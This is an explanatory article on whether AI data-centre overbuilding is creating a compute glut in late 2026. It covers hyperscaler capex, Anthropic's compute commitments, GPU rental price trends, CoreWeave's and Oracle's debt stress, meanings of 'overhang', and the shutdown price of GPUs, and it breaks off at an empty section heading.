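# What an AI compute glut would do to capabilities, competition and safety spending

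## What an overbuild is, and three meanings of "overhang"

An AI compute glut is a period in which the world has more AI computing capacity than customers will rent at a price that covers the cost of building it. Analysts disagree about whether one is coming. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) puts the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at roughly $750 billion, almost all of it for AI. (Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply.) If the builders have overestimated demand, cheap computing might speed up AI development. It might also bankrupt some AI developers, and the survivors might cut safety work.

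### Compute, and who pays for it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure it in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chip-hours. Most of the chips are GPUs, which were originally designed for computer graphics. Nvidia dominates the GPU market, but Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which people often call GPUs too. Training, which makes a model, competes for the same machines as inference, which runs the finished model for users.

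The owner of a data centre pays for land, construction, cooling, networking and power as well as chips. Builders measure sites in gigawatts of electrical power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that a gigawatt costs very roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, and that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts that year.

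Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of them rent their chips, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The owners are mostly hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that can pay for much of their building out of profits. Epoch AI also counts Meta and Oracle, and estimates that the five together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is both a hyperscaler and a frontier lab, and it divides its chips between DeepMind, its other products and outside cloud customers.

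Neoclouds are younger companies that rent out GPUs bought largely with borrowed money. MacCarthy notes that the leading customers of CoreWeave, a prominent neocloud, are OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, so even a hyperscaler may rent GPUs from another company. Smaller customers rent GPUs too, some of them to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI pointed out that the top frontier labs were still not using a large part of the world's AI compute.

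Whether a company owns or rents its computing hardware largely determines who loses when prices fall. An owner has already spent the money. A tenant on a short contract can pay less the next month, but one who has promised to pay a fixed price for ten years is in much the same position as an owner. Anthropic's position is unusually well documented because the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counts at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases, much of it owed whether or not anyone uses the machines, and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The total depends on what is counted. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $542 billion to $567 billion from the same filing. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute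 Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses an amended version filed in November and gives $900.9 billion for all purchase and lease obligations. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the first twelve months.

Anthropic's customers have promised far less. Many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Kahn reports that the company has been trying to move business customers onto multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments by offering lower prices.

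Lenders finance the landlords. In one part of Anthropic's build-out that Epoch AI describes, about $15.2 billion of loans pays for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google has agreed to give conditional support if the operator, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. So a shortfall in a lab's sales can cause a loss for a firm that doesn't train models.

### When capacity becomes an overbuild

An overbuild is capacity that its owner cannot sell at a price covering the full cost of building it. The chips may still be in use. Similarly, a landlord who pays $2,000 a month in mortgage and upkeep on a flat but can rent it out for only $1,500 has made a bad investment, even though the flat is occupied. For AI, the equivalent of rent is the rental price, which is what a customer pays to use one GPU for one hour. A glut is the period in which overbuilt capacity pushes that price below full cost.

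Even sensible companies can overbuild, mainly because they have to order capacity so long before they need it.

TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, told investors in January that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on capital investment that year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the money would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and a little in 2027. The spending was mainly for capacity in 2028 and 2029. Power takes longer to arrange. One cloud company told Wei that it had begun planning its electricity supply five or six years earlier. Amodei estimates that a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve.

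Amodei worked through an example of this using Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If the company trusted the trend, it might commit to buying $1 trillion of compute a year for five years, starting at the end of 2027. If revenue then grew only fivefold a year, it would be $250 billion against a bill of $1 trillion. If the trend slipped by a year, revenue would be $100 billion. Amodei thought that even $800 billion in revenue would mean bankruptcy, and that no hedge could prevent it.

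That looks like a good reason to order less, and Anthropic says it does hold back. At a conference in December 2025, EconoTimes reports, Amodei said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. But a lab that buys too little compute loses customers to competitors when it can't serve them, and it has less compute for research. In a simplified example from the interview with Patel, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers who pay $150 billion, and uses the other half for research, so it makes $50 billion. If more customers turn up than the lab expected, profits rise and research gets less compute. With fewer customers, the lab loses money but has plenty of machines for training its next model. A company that expects to lose its customers as soon as its models fall behind may well prefer to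 risk buying too much compute, as long as the losses wouldn't put it out of business.

Labs also respond to what their rivals buy. Amodei asked whether a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but added that the competitor might go bankrupt first. Both points seem right to buyers who copy their rivals and to cautious buyers. Each large order makes a larger order look prudent to everyone else, but it also raises the chance that somebody has bought too much.

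An overbuild can happen even when every lab forecasts demand correctly. Suppose four labs all predict, correctly, that the market in 2028 will need 100 units of compute. Each has a decent product and plans to win two-fifths of the business, so together they order 160 units. No single plan is absurd. The error shows up only when someone adds the plans together, and no one is responsible for doing that. MacCarthy makes the general point that investors are free to seek the largest return "even if the collective result is an economic crash."

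Orders are also hard to add up, because some data-centre companies ask several electric utilities for the same power, so one project appears in the queue two or three times. MacCarthy says utilities have started to purge these "phantom" requests with stricter requirements. Wei, who admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, spent three or four months asking customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. They showed Wei evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and Wei also checked that they were rich enough to pay. This is a reasonable check against bluffing, but a much weaker one against the problem of the four labs, since each lab would have answered honestly. Wei said "I do not know" when asked whether the good times could last three to five years.

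The same long delays can also leave the industry with too little capacity. MacCarthy, who expects a glut, begins by saying that AI data centres are currently in short supply. Ordering early makes large errors likely, and the fear of falling behind pushes companies towards building too much, but neither guarantees a glut or determines when one would come.

### A fall in share prices is something else

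A stock-market crash in early November 2026 wiped out about $3 trillion, according to *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026). President Trump blamed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus blame a growing recognition, already visible in October, that AI revenue would probably not match the investment. Under either explanation, investors were revising their expectations of future profits. They could do that even during a shortage, with every GPU rented out at a good price, and they seem to have done so.

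An overbuild can also happen without a crash. A hyperscaler might fill a few buildings with chips that never earn back their cost, yet its shares might still rise because its advertising or ordinary cloud business did well that year. Or investors might have expected the loss and marked the shares down long before. A privately held neocloud has no listed shares that could fall.

A share-price crash and a compute glut affect each other, and a crash can even prevent the glut that investors feared. When shares fall, companies find it harder to raise money for new data centres, and they may cancel enough projects in time to avoid an oversupply.

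### Overhang

Three quite different ideas go by the name "overhang" in discussions of AI and money, and one small bakery can illustrate all of them.

A **compute overhang** exists when developers already have compute that they could quickly turn to training or running much stronger AI than is now in use. A bakery that uses two of its ten ovens is in a similar position, since it can fill a large order without building more. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers define the term in several ways, and recommends avoiding it or defining it every time. The best definition it offers is that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. *Hardware overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses the term for a situation where the hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when someone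 writes the software. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a new algorithm that gets far more out of existing machines. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a ban on AI progress during which chips keep improving, and doubts that a jump would follow. A glut differs from all of these in its cause, since the chips would be spare because nobody would pay full price for them.

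A **capability overhang** is the gap between what AI systems do now and what they could soon do with resources that already exist. In the bakery, it corresponds to the wedding cakes that the baker could be selling by next month with the current ovens and staff, but isn't. Spare compute can widen this gap, but so can a better way of using a model that is already running. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. It measures that gap by comparing how much reasoning the models do for subscribers on the same plan, and finds that a user at the 95th percentile draws on seven times as much as the median user. Teaching people to use the tools might close this narrower gap, but it wouldn't produce a stronger model that a lab could train and hasn't.

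**Debt overhang** is a term from corporate finance. Say the bakery is worth $200,000 and owes $300,000. A new oven would cost $20,000 and add $30,000 to the value of the business, so it is worth buying. But the bakery would then be worth $230,000, still less than the debt, and in a bankruptcy the lenders would collect the whole gain. The owner would have paid $20,000 for nothing, so the owner doesn't buy the oven. A distressed firm, meaning one that markets expect may fail to pay its debts, can turn down worthwhile spending for the same reason. That could include spending on safety, particularly where the benefit comes late or goes mostly to outsiders.

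Market reporters often use "overhang" in a fourth sense, to mean unsold stock. A headline about a chip overhang may mean only that a distributor's warehouse is full.

### The chain of claims

The worry about a glut runs through six claims.

1. **Prices fall.** Overbuilt capacity pushes the rental price of a GPU below full cost. Demand might catch up first, or long contracts might keep the spare machines off the market.
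2. **Spare compute finds users.** Someone takes the cheap capacity and does something new with it. The alternative is that owners switch machines off, or never finish installing them.
3. **Capabilities jump.** Developers turn the extra compute into much stronger AI, sooner than they otherwise would have. This needs researchers, ideas and money as well as chips, and the spare compute may go into serving more people with the same models.
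4. **Firms merge.** Companies that borrowed to build run out of cash, and richer ones buy them or their equipment. Patient lenders could keep a weak firm going for years, and competition authorities could block a sale.
5. **Safety spending falls.** Firms short of money cut the staff, compute, testing and accepted delay that they devote to preventing harm from their AI systems. Laws or large customers might insist on that work, though, and some firms may regard it as part of the product.
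6. **Racing worsens.** Race dynamics are the pressure on rival developers to cut safety so as not to fall behind. Cheap compute could let more competitors in and raise that pressure; bankruptcies could lower it by leaving fewer of them.

The failure of one claim sometimes undermines the next, but each can also fail separately. A lab that is running out of cash may cut its safety team whether or not anyone's capabilities have jumped, and lenders can force a merger while every GPU is busy. The full sequence is much less likely to be true than any single claim. If each of the six claims independently had a 70% chance of being true, all six would be true only about 12% of the time.

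## Signs for and against a surplus of AI compute in December 2026

### How much AI would have to earn

A rough way to look for an overbuild is to work out how much customers would have to spend on AI each year to cover the cost of the data centres. Harris Kupperman, who runs the hedge fund Praetorian Capital, did this for the data centres of 2025 in Pracap's *Global Crossing Is Reborn…*, a post named after a fibre-optic company that went bankrupt in 2002. Kupperman assumed that about a quarter of the cost is land and buildings, which last 30 years. About 40% is power, cooling and wiring, which last ten, and about 35% is GPUs, which are obsolete in three to five. He settled on an average life of ten years, so data centres costing $400 billion would lose $40 billion of value a year. He also guessed that their owners would keep 25% of revenue after paying for running costs such as electricity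 and staff. To break even, they would need

$400 billion ÷ (10 years × 25%) = $160 billion a year.

Kupperman expected them to earn $15 billion to $20 billion.

Both assumptions are shaky. Kupperman wrote of the 25% margin, "I have no idea. It just sounds right", and doubling it would halve the revenue needed. The ten-year life is too generous. If the chips last four years, Kupperman's three categories lose about $54 billion of value a year, which takes about $217 billion of revenue to cover. In a follow-up, *An AI Addendum*, he raised the estimate to $320 billion or more, which is what the formula gives for an average life of five years or less. *AI Data Centers* (2025), a summary of both posts, puts the required revenue at about $400 billion, against actual revenue of $70 billion to $100 billion.

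The builders have spent much more since then. MacCarthy puts four companies' 2026 spending at roughly $750 billion. By the same formula, that requires $300 billion of revenue a year with a ten-year life, or $600 billion with a five-year life. Adding the revenue needed to recoup the cost of the 2025 data centres brings the annual total to $460 billion or $920 billion.

The usual reply is that AI revenue is growing extremely fast. Anthropic's annualized sales rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion by the spring of 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Suppose the whole industry earned $85 billion in 2025 and its revenue doubles every year. Revenue would pass $460 billion in 2028 and $920 billion in 2029. Doubling isn't an unreasonable assumption, since one of the largest sellers nearly tripled its sales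 in a quarter. But by then most of the GPUs bought in 2025 would be near the end of their useful life, and companies would have built much more, so the revenue target would be higher.

An industry can also fail this test for years before any GPUs sit idle, because investors pay many of the bills. A lab that has just raised $50 billion can pay for compute even if revenue from its own customers doesn't cover the cost, and its cloud provider then reports healthy revenue. The arithmetic therefore indicates how well the industry must eventually do, but rental prices are better evidence of whether there is a surplus now.

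### Rents before the autumn of 2026

People have already announced the end of the GPU boom once. Renting an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, cost as much as $8 an hour that year and about $2 by late 2024, when the AI entrepreneur Eugene Cheah published an essay arguing that the GPU bubble had burst.

SemiAnalysis tracks the price of one-year H100 rental contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. The price reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40%, to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected it to keep falling, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could do the same work more cheaply.

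Compute was scarce mainly because AI agents, image and video generators and open-weight models all used far more of it than providers had planned for. Supply also fell short. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. SemiAnalysis found that by March customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

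That reversal is a reason not to treat a fall in rents as proof that demand has failed. (It is not, of course, a reason to expect every fall to reverse.)

GPU rents kept rising for months. Silicon Data, which collects GPU prices, found that the spot price of a B200, a Blackwell chip, was 28% higher in November than in May, according to the Chinese news bulletin *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* from 钛媒体. The spot price is what customers pay to use a GPU right away without a long commitment. Over the same period, the price of 12-month contracts rose by 22% and that of 24-month contracts by only 14%. One would expect this pattern if customers thought the shortage would ease and refused to pay shortage prices for two years.

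### The declines since October

Rental prices fell first for the newest chips. By 24 November, a B300 (an improved Blackwell) cost about 24% less to rent than at its mid-October peak. The H200 was about 16% below its November high, and the B200 about 9%. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, takes these figures from Ornn, which compiles the prices of completed rentals.

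Rents on B300 and GB300 contracts then fell too, by 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis findings cited in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). It was the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts. The GB300 packages the same GPUs as the B300 with an Nvidia processor, and data centres usually install it in racks with very fast internal links.

The most discussed price cut came from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres and rents GPUs to rival AI developers. SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients in late November that SpaceX had lowered its rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20% to 35%. The new rate is close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google already pay, so small renters no longer pay a premium.

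SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX is offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about 23% below the market rate. Neither company has confirmed this, and Anthropic's reasons are unclear. In May, Anthropic announced a deal for more than 220,000 of SpaceX's GPUs. The Liberty Times (自由時報) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, neither side can cancel some of the contracts until January 2027 and others until March. After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

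A lab might return old chips because it has too much compute or because it has found better chips for the money. Either reason is bad for the owner of the old chips. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion on purchases and leases over the next twelve months, so it is not leaving the market, and the second reason seems more likely.

| Date | Chip and type of price | US dollars per GPU-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
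| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| 24 November 2026 | H200, completed rentals | 6.53 | 自由時報 |
| Late November 2026 | Blackwell, small SpaceX cluster | 10 to 12 (was 15 to 15.50) | 自由時報 |
| Early 2027 | H200, SpaceX's offer to new tenants | about 5 | 自由時報 |

A one-year contract and a completed rental aren't the same product, so these prices support only loose comparisons. Still, SpaceX's discounted H200s would cost more than twice what an H100 cost in March, and the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory. A glut, in the sense of rents below the full cost of building, does not look like this. (How far rents could fall from here is a separate question.)

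The fall wasn't uniform either. In the week to 28 November, the B300's implied rental price fell another 5.7%, to $10.85, but the B200's rose 4.7%, to $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Prices for the older H100 and H200 also rose that week. In a glut, one would expect prices for the oldest chips to fall most.

### A frozen market thaws

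SemiAnalysis attributes the November fall to new supply rather than weak demand. For most of 2026, it says, customers struggled to rent GPUs for terms shorter than three years, because large labs and hyperscalers with better access to finance had tied up almost all the new chips in contracts of up to five years. The few shorter deals were made at prices that largely reflected desperation. When new capacity arrived, buyers could bargain again. A customer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027, which helps the smaller labs that the long contracts had shut out.

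Some of this capacity comes from AICP, an Nvidia programme with partners such as Firmus and SharonAI. They are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building as much as 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short terms without waiting for tenants to sign. By SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb, 50 megawatts runs about 24,000 GB300s, so 3 gigawatts would run about 1.4 million.

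A further 300 megawatts or so of data-centre capacity, enough for about 144,000 GB300s, is available to rent because of a new US export rule. The Commerce Department has barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, quotes reporting by The Information that the rule will probably make more chips available in the United States. These GPUs already existed, and people wanted to use them. The rule lowers rents for everyone else by excluding those customers, but it can only do so once.

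New supply can also be the start of an overbuild, and a company that builds 3 gigawatts before it has tenants is taking the risk that leads to one. A 10% fall in November fits either a harmless increase in supply or the start of an overbuild. The two readings have different implications for 2027, when much more hardware arrives. Parekh notes that JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

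Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that the market has split in two, 凤凰网 reports. He said rents for large clusters with fast networks are still climbing steeply, and only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs that don't need fast networks are getting cheaper. He added that SpaceX itself urgently wants to rent GB300s, but only ones that are already switched on, to run its Grok models so that it can keep the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre for training.

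The distinction makes sense technically. Training a large model means splitting the work across thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, so 20 separate clusters of 1,000 GPUs can't replace one cluster of 20,000. The distinction would also explain how SpaceX could be cutting rents and looking for compute in the same two weeks. But SpaceX owns some of the large clusters, so Musk gains if customers believe that rents for them are rising, and the parties to such leases rarely publish the terms. SpaceX's price cut is evidence that small renters stopped paying more than large ones, but not that large ones started paying more.

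Another sign of spare capacity is that some AI developers are subletting servers they turned out not to need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

On the other side, many of the planned data centres may never open. Parekh (2026), in an October issue of *AI*, cites a count of at least 47 large projects that developers delayed or withdrew, or that authorities blocked, in 2026. The research firm Bernstein considered only about 35% of the US pipeline credible. If that is right, glut forecasts based on adding up announced projects will be far too high.

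### Cheaper tokens, dearer chips

Labs charge many customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often part of a word. Token prices have fallen sharply in 2026. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Between late August and late November, Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% while B200 rents rose by 48%, according to Parekh's figures. Phillips concludes that the industry's costs exceed what it can charge, and by a growing margin.

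The two prices alone don't show that, because a GPU-hour now produces more tokens. SemiAnalysis has written that Blackwell chips can generate 30 times as many tokens per second on demanding work as Hopper chips did a year earlier. If a chip rents for twice as much and produces 30 times as many tokens, the cost of each token falls by 93%. But that gain took a year and a new generation of hardware. To keep the same margin since August, a lab paying the new B200 rent and charging the new token price would have needed about 2.9 times as many tokens from each GPU-hour. Better software might have provided some of that increase, but it seems a lot for three months.

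Customers' total spending matters more for a glut than the number of tokens they use. If the price of tokens halves, customers have to use twice as many to keep their spending level. Phillips reports that usage has surged but that spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at the corporate payments company Ramp, said that businesses can now get a lot of work done with a fairly cheap model, and that "the most AI-pilled companies are slowing down their spends the fastest". Ramp's customers are only part of the economy, but if the heaviest users economise first, others may well copy them.

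Optimists answer with the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. Phillips accepts that this is happening with tokens. But extra usage won't help the owners recover what they paid if customers' spending barely grows with it.

### CoreWeave, Oracle and their lenders

CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices in mid-October, around the time B300 rents peaked. So something other than a GPU surplus must have first alarmed lenders, and the way CoreWeave borrows explains a good part of their alarm.

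CoreWeave pays for much of its equipment with a separate loan for each group of customer contracts. It places the GPUs and the contracts in a subsidiary, which borwows against them. Customers' payments go to the subsidiary and repay the loan before the parent company gets anything. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines seven of these agreements and finds that the loans cover 60% to 90% of the equipment's cost. The parent must fund the rest, plus its overheads and the interest on its own bonds. In the first nine months of 2026, CoreWeave's debt grew by a net $25.9 billion, of which only about $8.0 billion was in the subsidiaries.

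CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), and press reports in October put the total at about $50 billion. These figures are compatible because the third-quarter changes listed by Cape Fear Advisors add up to another $12.1 billion of debt.

Fairly small events triggered the panic. On 13 October the investor Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of a CoreWeave bond's yield on X, and Musk replied "Yikes". The next day CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 15% and Oracle's by 8.8%, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026). A week later a South Korean neocloud, Elice Group, lost 32% on its first day of trading. By then one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds traded at about 79 cents on the dollar, a yield of about 16%, according to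 *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026). CoreWeave's loans secured on chips and contracts still traded at 97 to 99 cents, so lenders evidently trusted the customers to pay but doubted that the parent company could keep raising money.

Another measure of that doubt is the price of default insurance, which investors buy in the form of credit default swaps. In mid-October it cost about 1,200 basis points a year to insure CoreWeave's debt, or 12% of the amount insured, according to Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), which reproduces a Reuters story. Traders conventionally assume that lenders recover 40% after a default, so the insurer would lose 60%. A premium of 12% a year is then fair if the yearly default rate is 12 ÷ 60, or 0.20, and the chance of a default within five years is

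1 − e^(−0.20 × 5) ≈ 63%.

BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) reports the same 63%, up from about 30% a year earlier. The real odds of default are probably lower, because sellers of default insurance also charge extra for taking the risk.

Lower GPU rents could make CoreWeave's debt harder to repay, because its customer contracts may end before the debt is paid off. The contracts last four to six years, about as long as the chips keep their value, but the debt lasts longer, according to Deutsche Bank, as cited by 董 in *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, an article on a Chinese financial site. CoreWeave also leases its buildings for 15 years or more. When a customer contract ends, CoreWeave has to find a new tenant for the old GPUs at the going rent, as SpaceX is now doing with the H200s. Under one of CoreWeave's loans, repayments stay the same when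 a customer contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree to reduce them.

SemiAnalysis is less worried, arguing that five-year contracts let neoclouds match their loans to their income and avoid most of the risk. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that the market was acting irrationally and that the company's $104 billion of contracted sales more than covered its debts. Deutsche Bank still recommended buying the shares, but estimated that over the next year CoreWeave would take in about $10 billion from operations and need about $45 billion for equipment.

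Other borrowers depend on CoreWeave's rent. Morgan Stanley counted 20 high-yield bonds that each finance data-centre capacity for particular tenants, worth $45.6 billion in all. CoreWeave is a tenant behind seven of them, worth $14.1 billion, and is usually the only tenant. In late September these seven yielded about 4 percentage points more than government debt, compared with about 2 points more where Google backs the tenant and 1.5 where Amazon rents the building. The buildings are similar, so the difference mostly reflects how much investors trust each tenant or its backer to pay the rent.

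Oracle is a larger worry. It has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, and in October the price of insuring its debt jumped by 36 basis points in two days, to 288. By the same formula, that implies about a 21% chance of default within five years. Its credit rating is in the lowest investment-grade band, and some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade debt. A downgrade to junk could force them to sell, as 董 explains, and spread losses to lenders who thought they were taking little risk.

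CoreWeave has found funding since October, but on narrower terms. On 10 November its executives said that it would issue no more unsecured debt at current yields and that it expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits within three months. This counts against a glut, since customers who pay for computing in advance presumably expect to need it. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that later that month banks were preparing a loan of about $4.5 billion at 7% to 7.5%, secured on GPUs that serve Meta. On the day the news broke, one of CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 18%. The company still has to repay about $11 billion of principal in 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it faced three months earlier.

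Tight credit, like falling share prices, may also hold back new supply. According to Parekh, companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June 2026 and only $23 billion in September. But the effect on supply would take a year or two to show, and chips already on order will arrive before then.

### Telling a lasting glut from a pause

It should become clear fairly soon how long and how widespread the fall in rents will be. The investor Tunguz estimated in April that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. If that still holds, the declines that began in mid-October should reach most contracts by mid-January 2027. In a pause, prices would drop once and then hold steady, with plenty of deals still being signed. A glut becomes much more likely if prices on one-year contracts for H100s and B200s fall every month through the spring while the next generation of chips arrives.

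Posted prices for on-demand GPUs are a poor early sign of a surplus because providers rarely change them. SemiAnalysis recommends watching the share of those GPUs in use.

The SpaceX leases are a good test of Musk's claim about large clusters. Anthropic gets the right to leave some of them in January and others in March. If it keeps its Blackwell chips at the same rent or a higher one, the weakness is probably confined to old chips and small clusters. If it gives those back too, or keeps them only at a large discount, the best hardware is no longer scarce. Another test is whether anyone takes the 50,000 H200s at $5.

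Growth in token usage is weak evidence about a surplus unless spending grows too, because the companies building the compute need revenue to cover their costs. If the heaviest users hold down their budgets for a few more quarters, the builders are unlikely to get the revenue they need.

CoreWeave's unsecured bonds are a noisy signal of a glut, because their price can collapse while all its GPUs are rented out. Its loans secured on chips and contracts are more informative. If those loans fell well below face value, or if customers like Meta and Microsoft began asking to shorten or reprice their contracts, lenders would be doubting the value of the compute itself.

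## How far the price of compute can fall

In a glut, the rent on a GPU can fall far below the cost of buying and housing it, because the owner has already spent that money. The owner can only choose between renting the GPU out and switching it off. Renting it out makes sense as long as the rent exceeds the costs that switching it off would save, mainly electricity, repairs and some staff. Economists call this the shutdown rule, and the rent that exactly equals those costs is the shutdown price.

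Debt doesn't change whether a GPU is worth running. If a company owes its bank $1.50 an hour on a GPU, it owes that money whether the GPU is on or off. If the company goes bankrupt, whoever takes over the GPU faces the same choice. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies technology bubbles, describes an early case in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s did terribly, but hardly any of the finished lines stood unused, because they earned enough to cover their running costs.

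### The cost of a GPU-hour

Suppose a GPU costs $50,000 with its share of the building, and customers rent it for 80% of the hours in five years. To recover its cost, it has to earn

$50,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760 × 0.8) ≈ $1.43 an hour.

A GPU that draws 2 kilowatts uses 16 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Two kilowatts is realistic, since SemiAnalysis's rule of thumb of 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts works out at about 2.1 kilowatts each. The other inputs are round numbers for illustration. They include 20 cents an hour for staff and repairs, and an 8% loan that the owner repays in equal yearly instalments over the GPU's life.

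| US dollars per rented hour | Five-year life | Three-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 1.43 | 2.38 |
| Interest | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Power | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Staff and repairs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Full cost** | **2.15** | **3.13** |
| **Shutdown price** | **0.36** | **0.36** |

If a GPU lasts five years, its owner loses money at any rent below $2.15 but keeps it running at any rent above 36 cents. The rent can therefore fall 83% below full cost before the owner switches the GPU off. If the GPU lasts three years, the rent can fall 88% below full cost.

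A shorter hardware life or a higher interest rate raises what the owner needs to earn but doesn't change the shutdown price. At 18%, the yield on one of CoreWeave's bonds in November, the full cost over five years would be $2.64 and the shutdown price would still be 36 cents. An owner that has promised to pay the electric utility whether or not it uses the power saves less by switching off, so its shutdown price is lower.

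The newest chips cost more than this. Amodei's very rough figure for a gigawatt was $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Spread over the roughly 480,000 GB300s that a gigawatt can run, that cost comes to about $3.00 to $4.50 per rented hour. In late November 2026, a B300, which is the same GPU in different packaging, rented for $10.85. If these figures are even roughly right, rents could fall by more than half before they reached full cost and a glut began. They could then lose most of their remaining value before owners started switching machines off.

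The shutdown price is a floor for GPU rents, which reach it only if there are more GPUs than customers want even at that price.

### How long a chip is worth running

A GPU's useful life ends when it stops being worth the electricity, which may be long before it breaks. Fibre-optic companies faced the same problem in the 1990s, when manufacturers brought out better fibre every 18 to 24 months. One of them, Level 3, laid 12 ducts along its American routes and left several empty so it could pull in new fibre later without digging. Its chief executive, James Crowe, had a rule of keeping an old cable until buying, installing and running a new one cost less than just running the old one (Silverman and Huntsberger, *Level (3) Communications in 2001*, Harvard Business School case study, 2001).

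Under that rule, old machines can stay in use for a long time. Suppose a new GPU costs twice as much to buy and run as the one in the table, or $4.30 an hour in full, including 72 cents of running costs. It would have to do about 12 times as much work as the old GPU to be worth buying purely as a replacement ($4.30 ÷ the old GPU's running cost of $0.36).

In a glut, however, somebody has already bought the new GPU, and it is idle. Its owner will accept any rent above 72 cents, and so can undercut the old GPU's owner if the new GPU does more than twice as much work. A glut therefore shortens the useful life of older chips, and an owner who planned on five years may get three.

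A shortage pushes up rents for older chips. H100 rents rose through the winter of 2025–26, even though a Blackwell's 30-fold advantage on demanding work is enough to retire an H100 from that work under either calculation.

Old chips are switched off in a glut, as happened to the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, TAT-8. The trade magazine Laser Focus World reports that TAT-8's operators shut it down in about 2002. The whole cable could carry 560 megabits per second, and by then a single wavelength of light in a newer cable carried 10,000.

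### How much more people buy when compute is cheap

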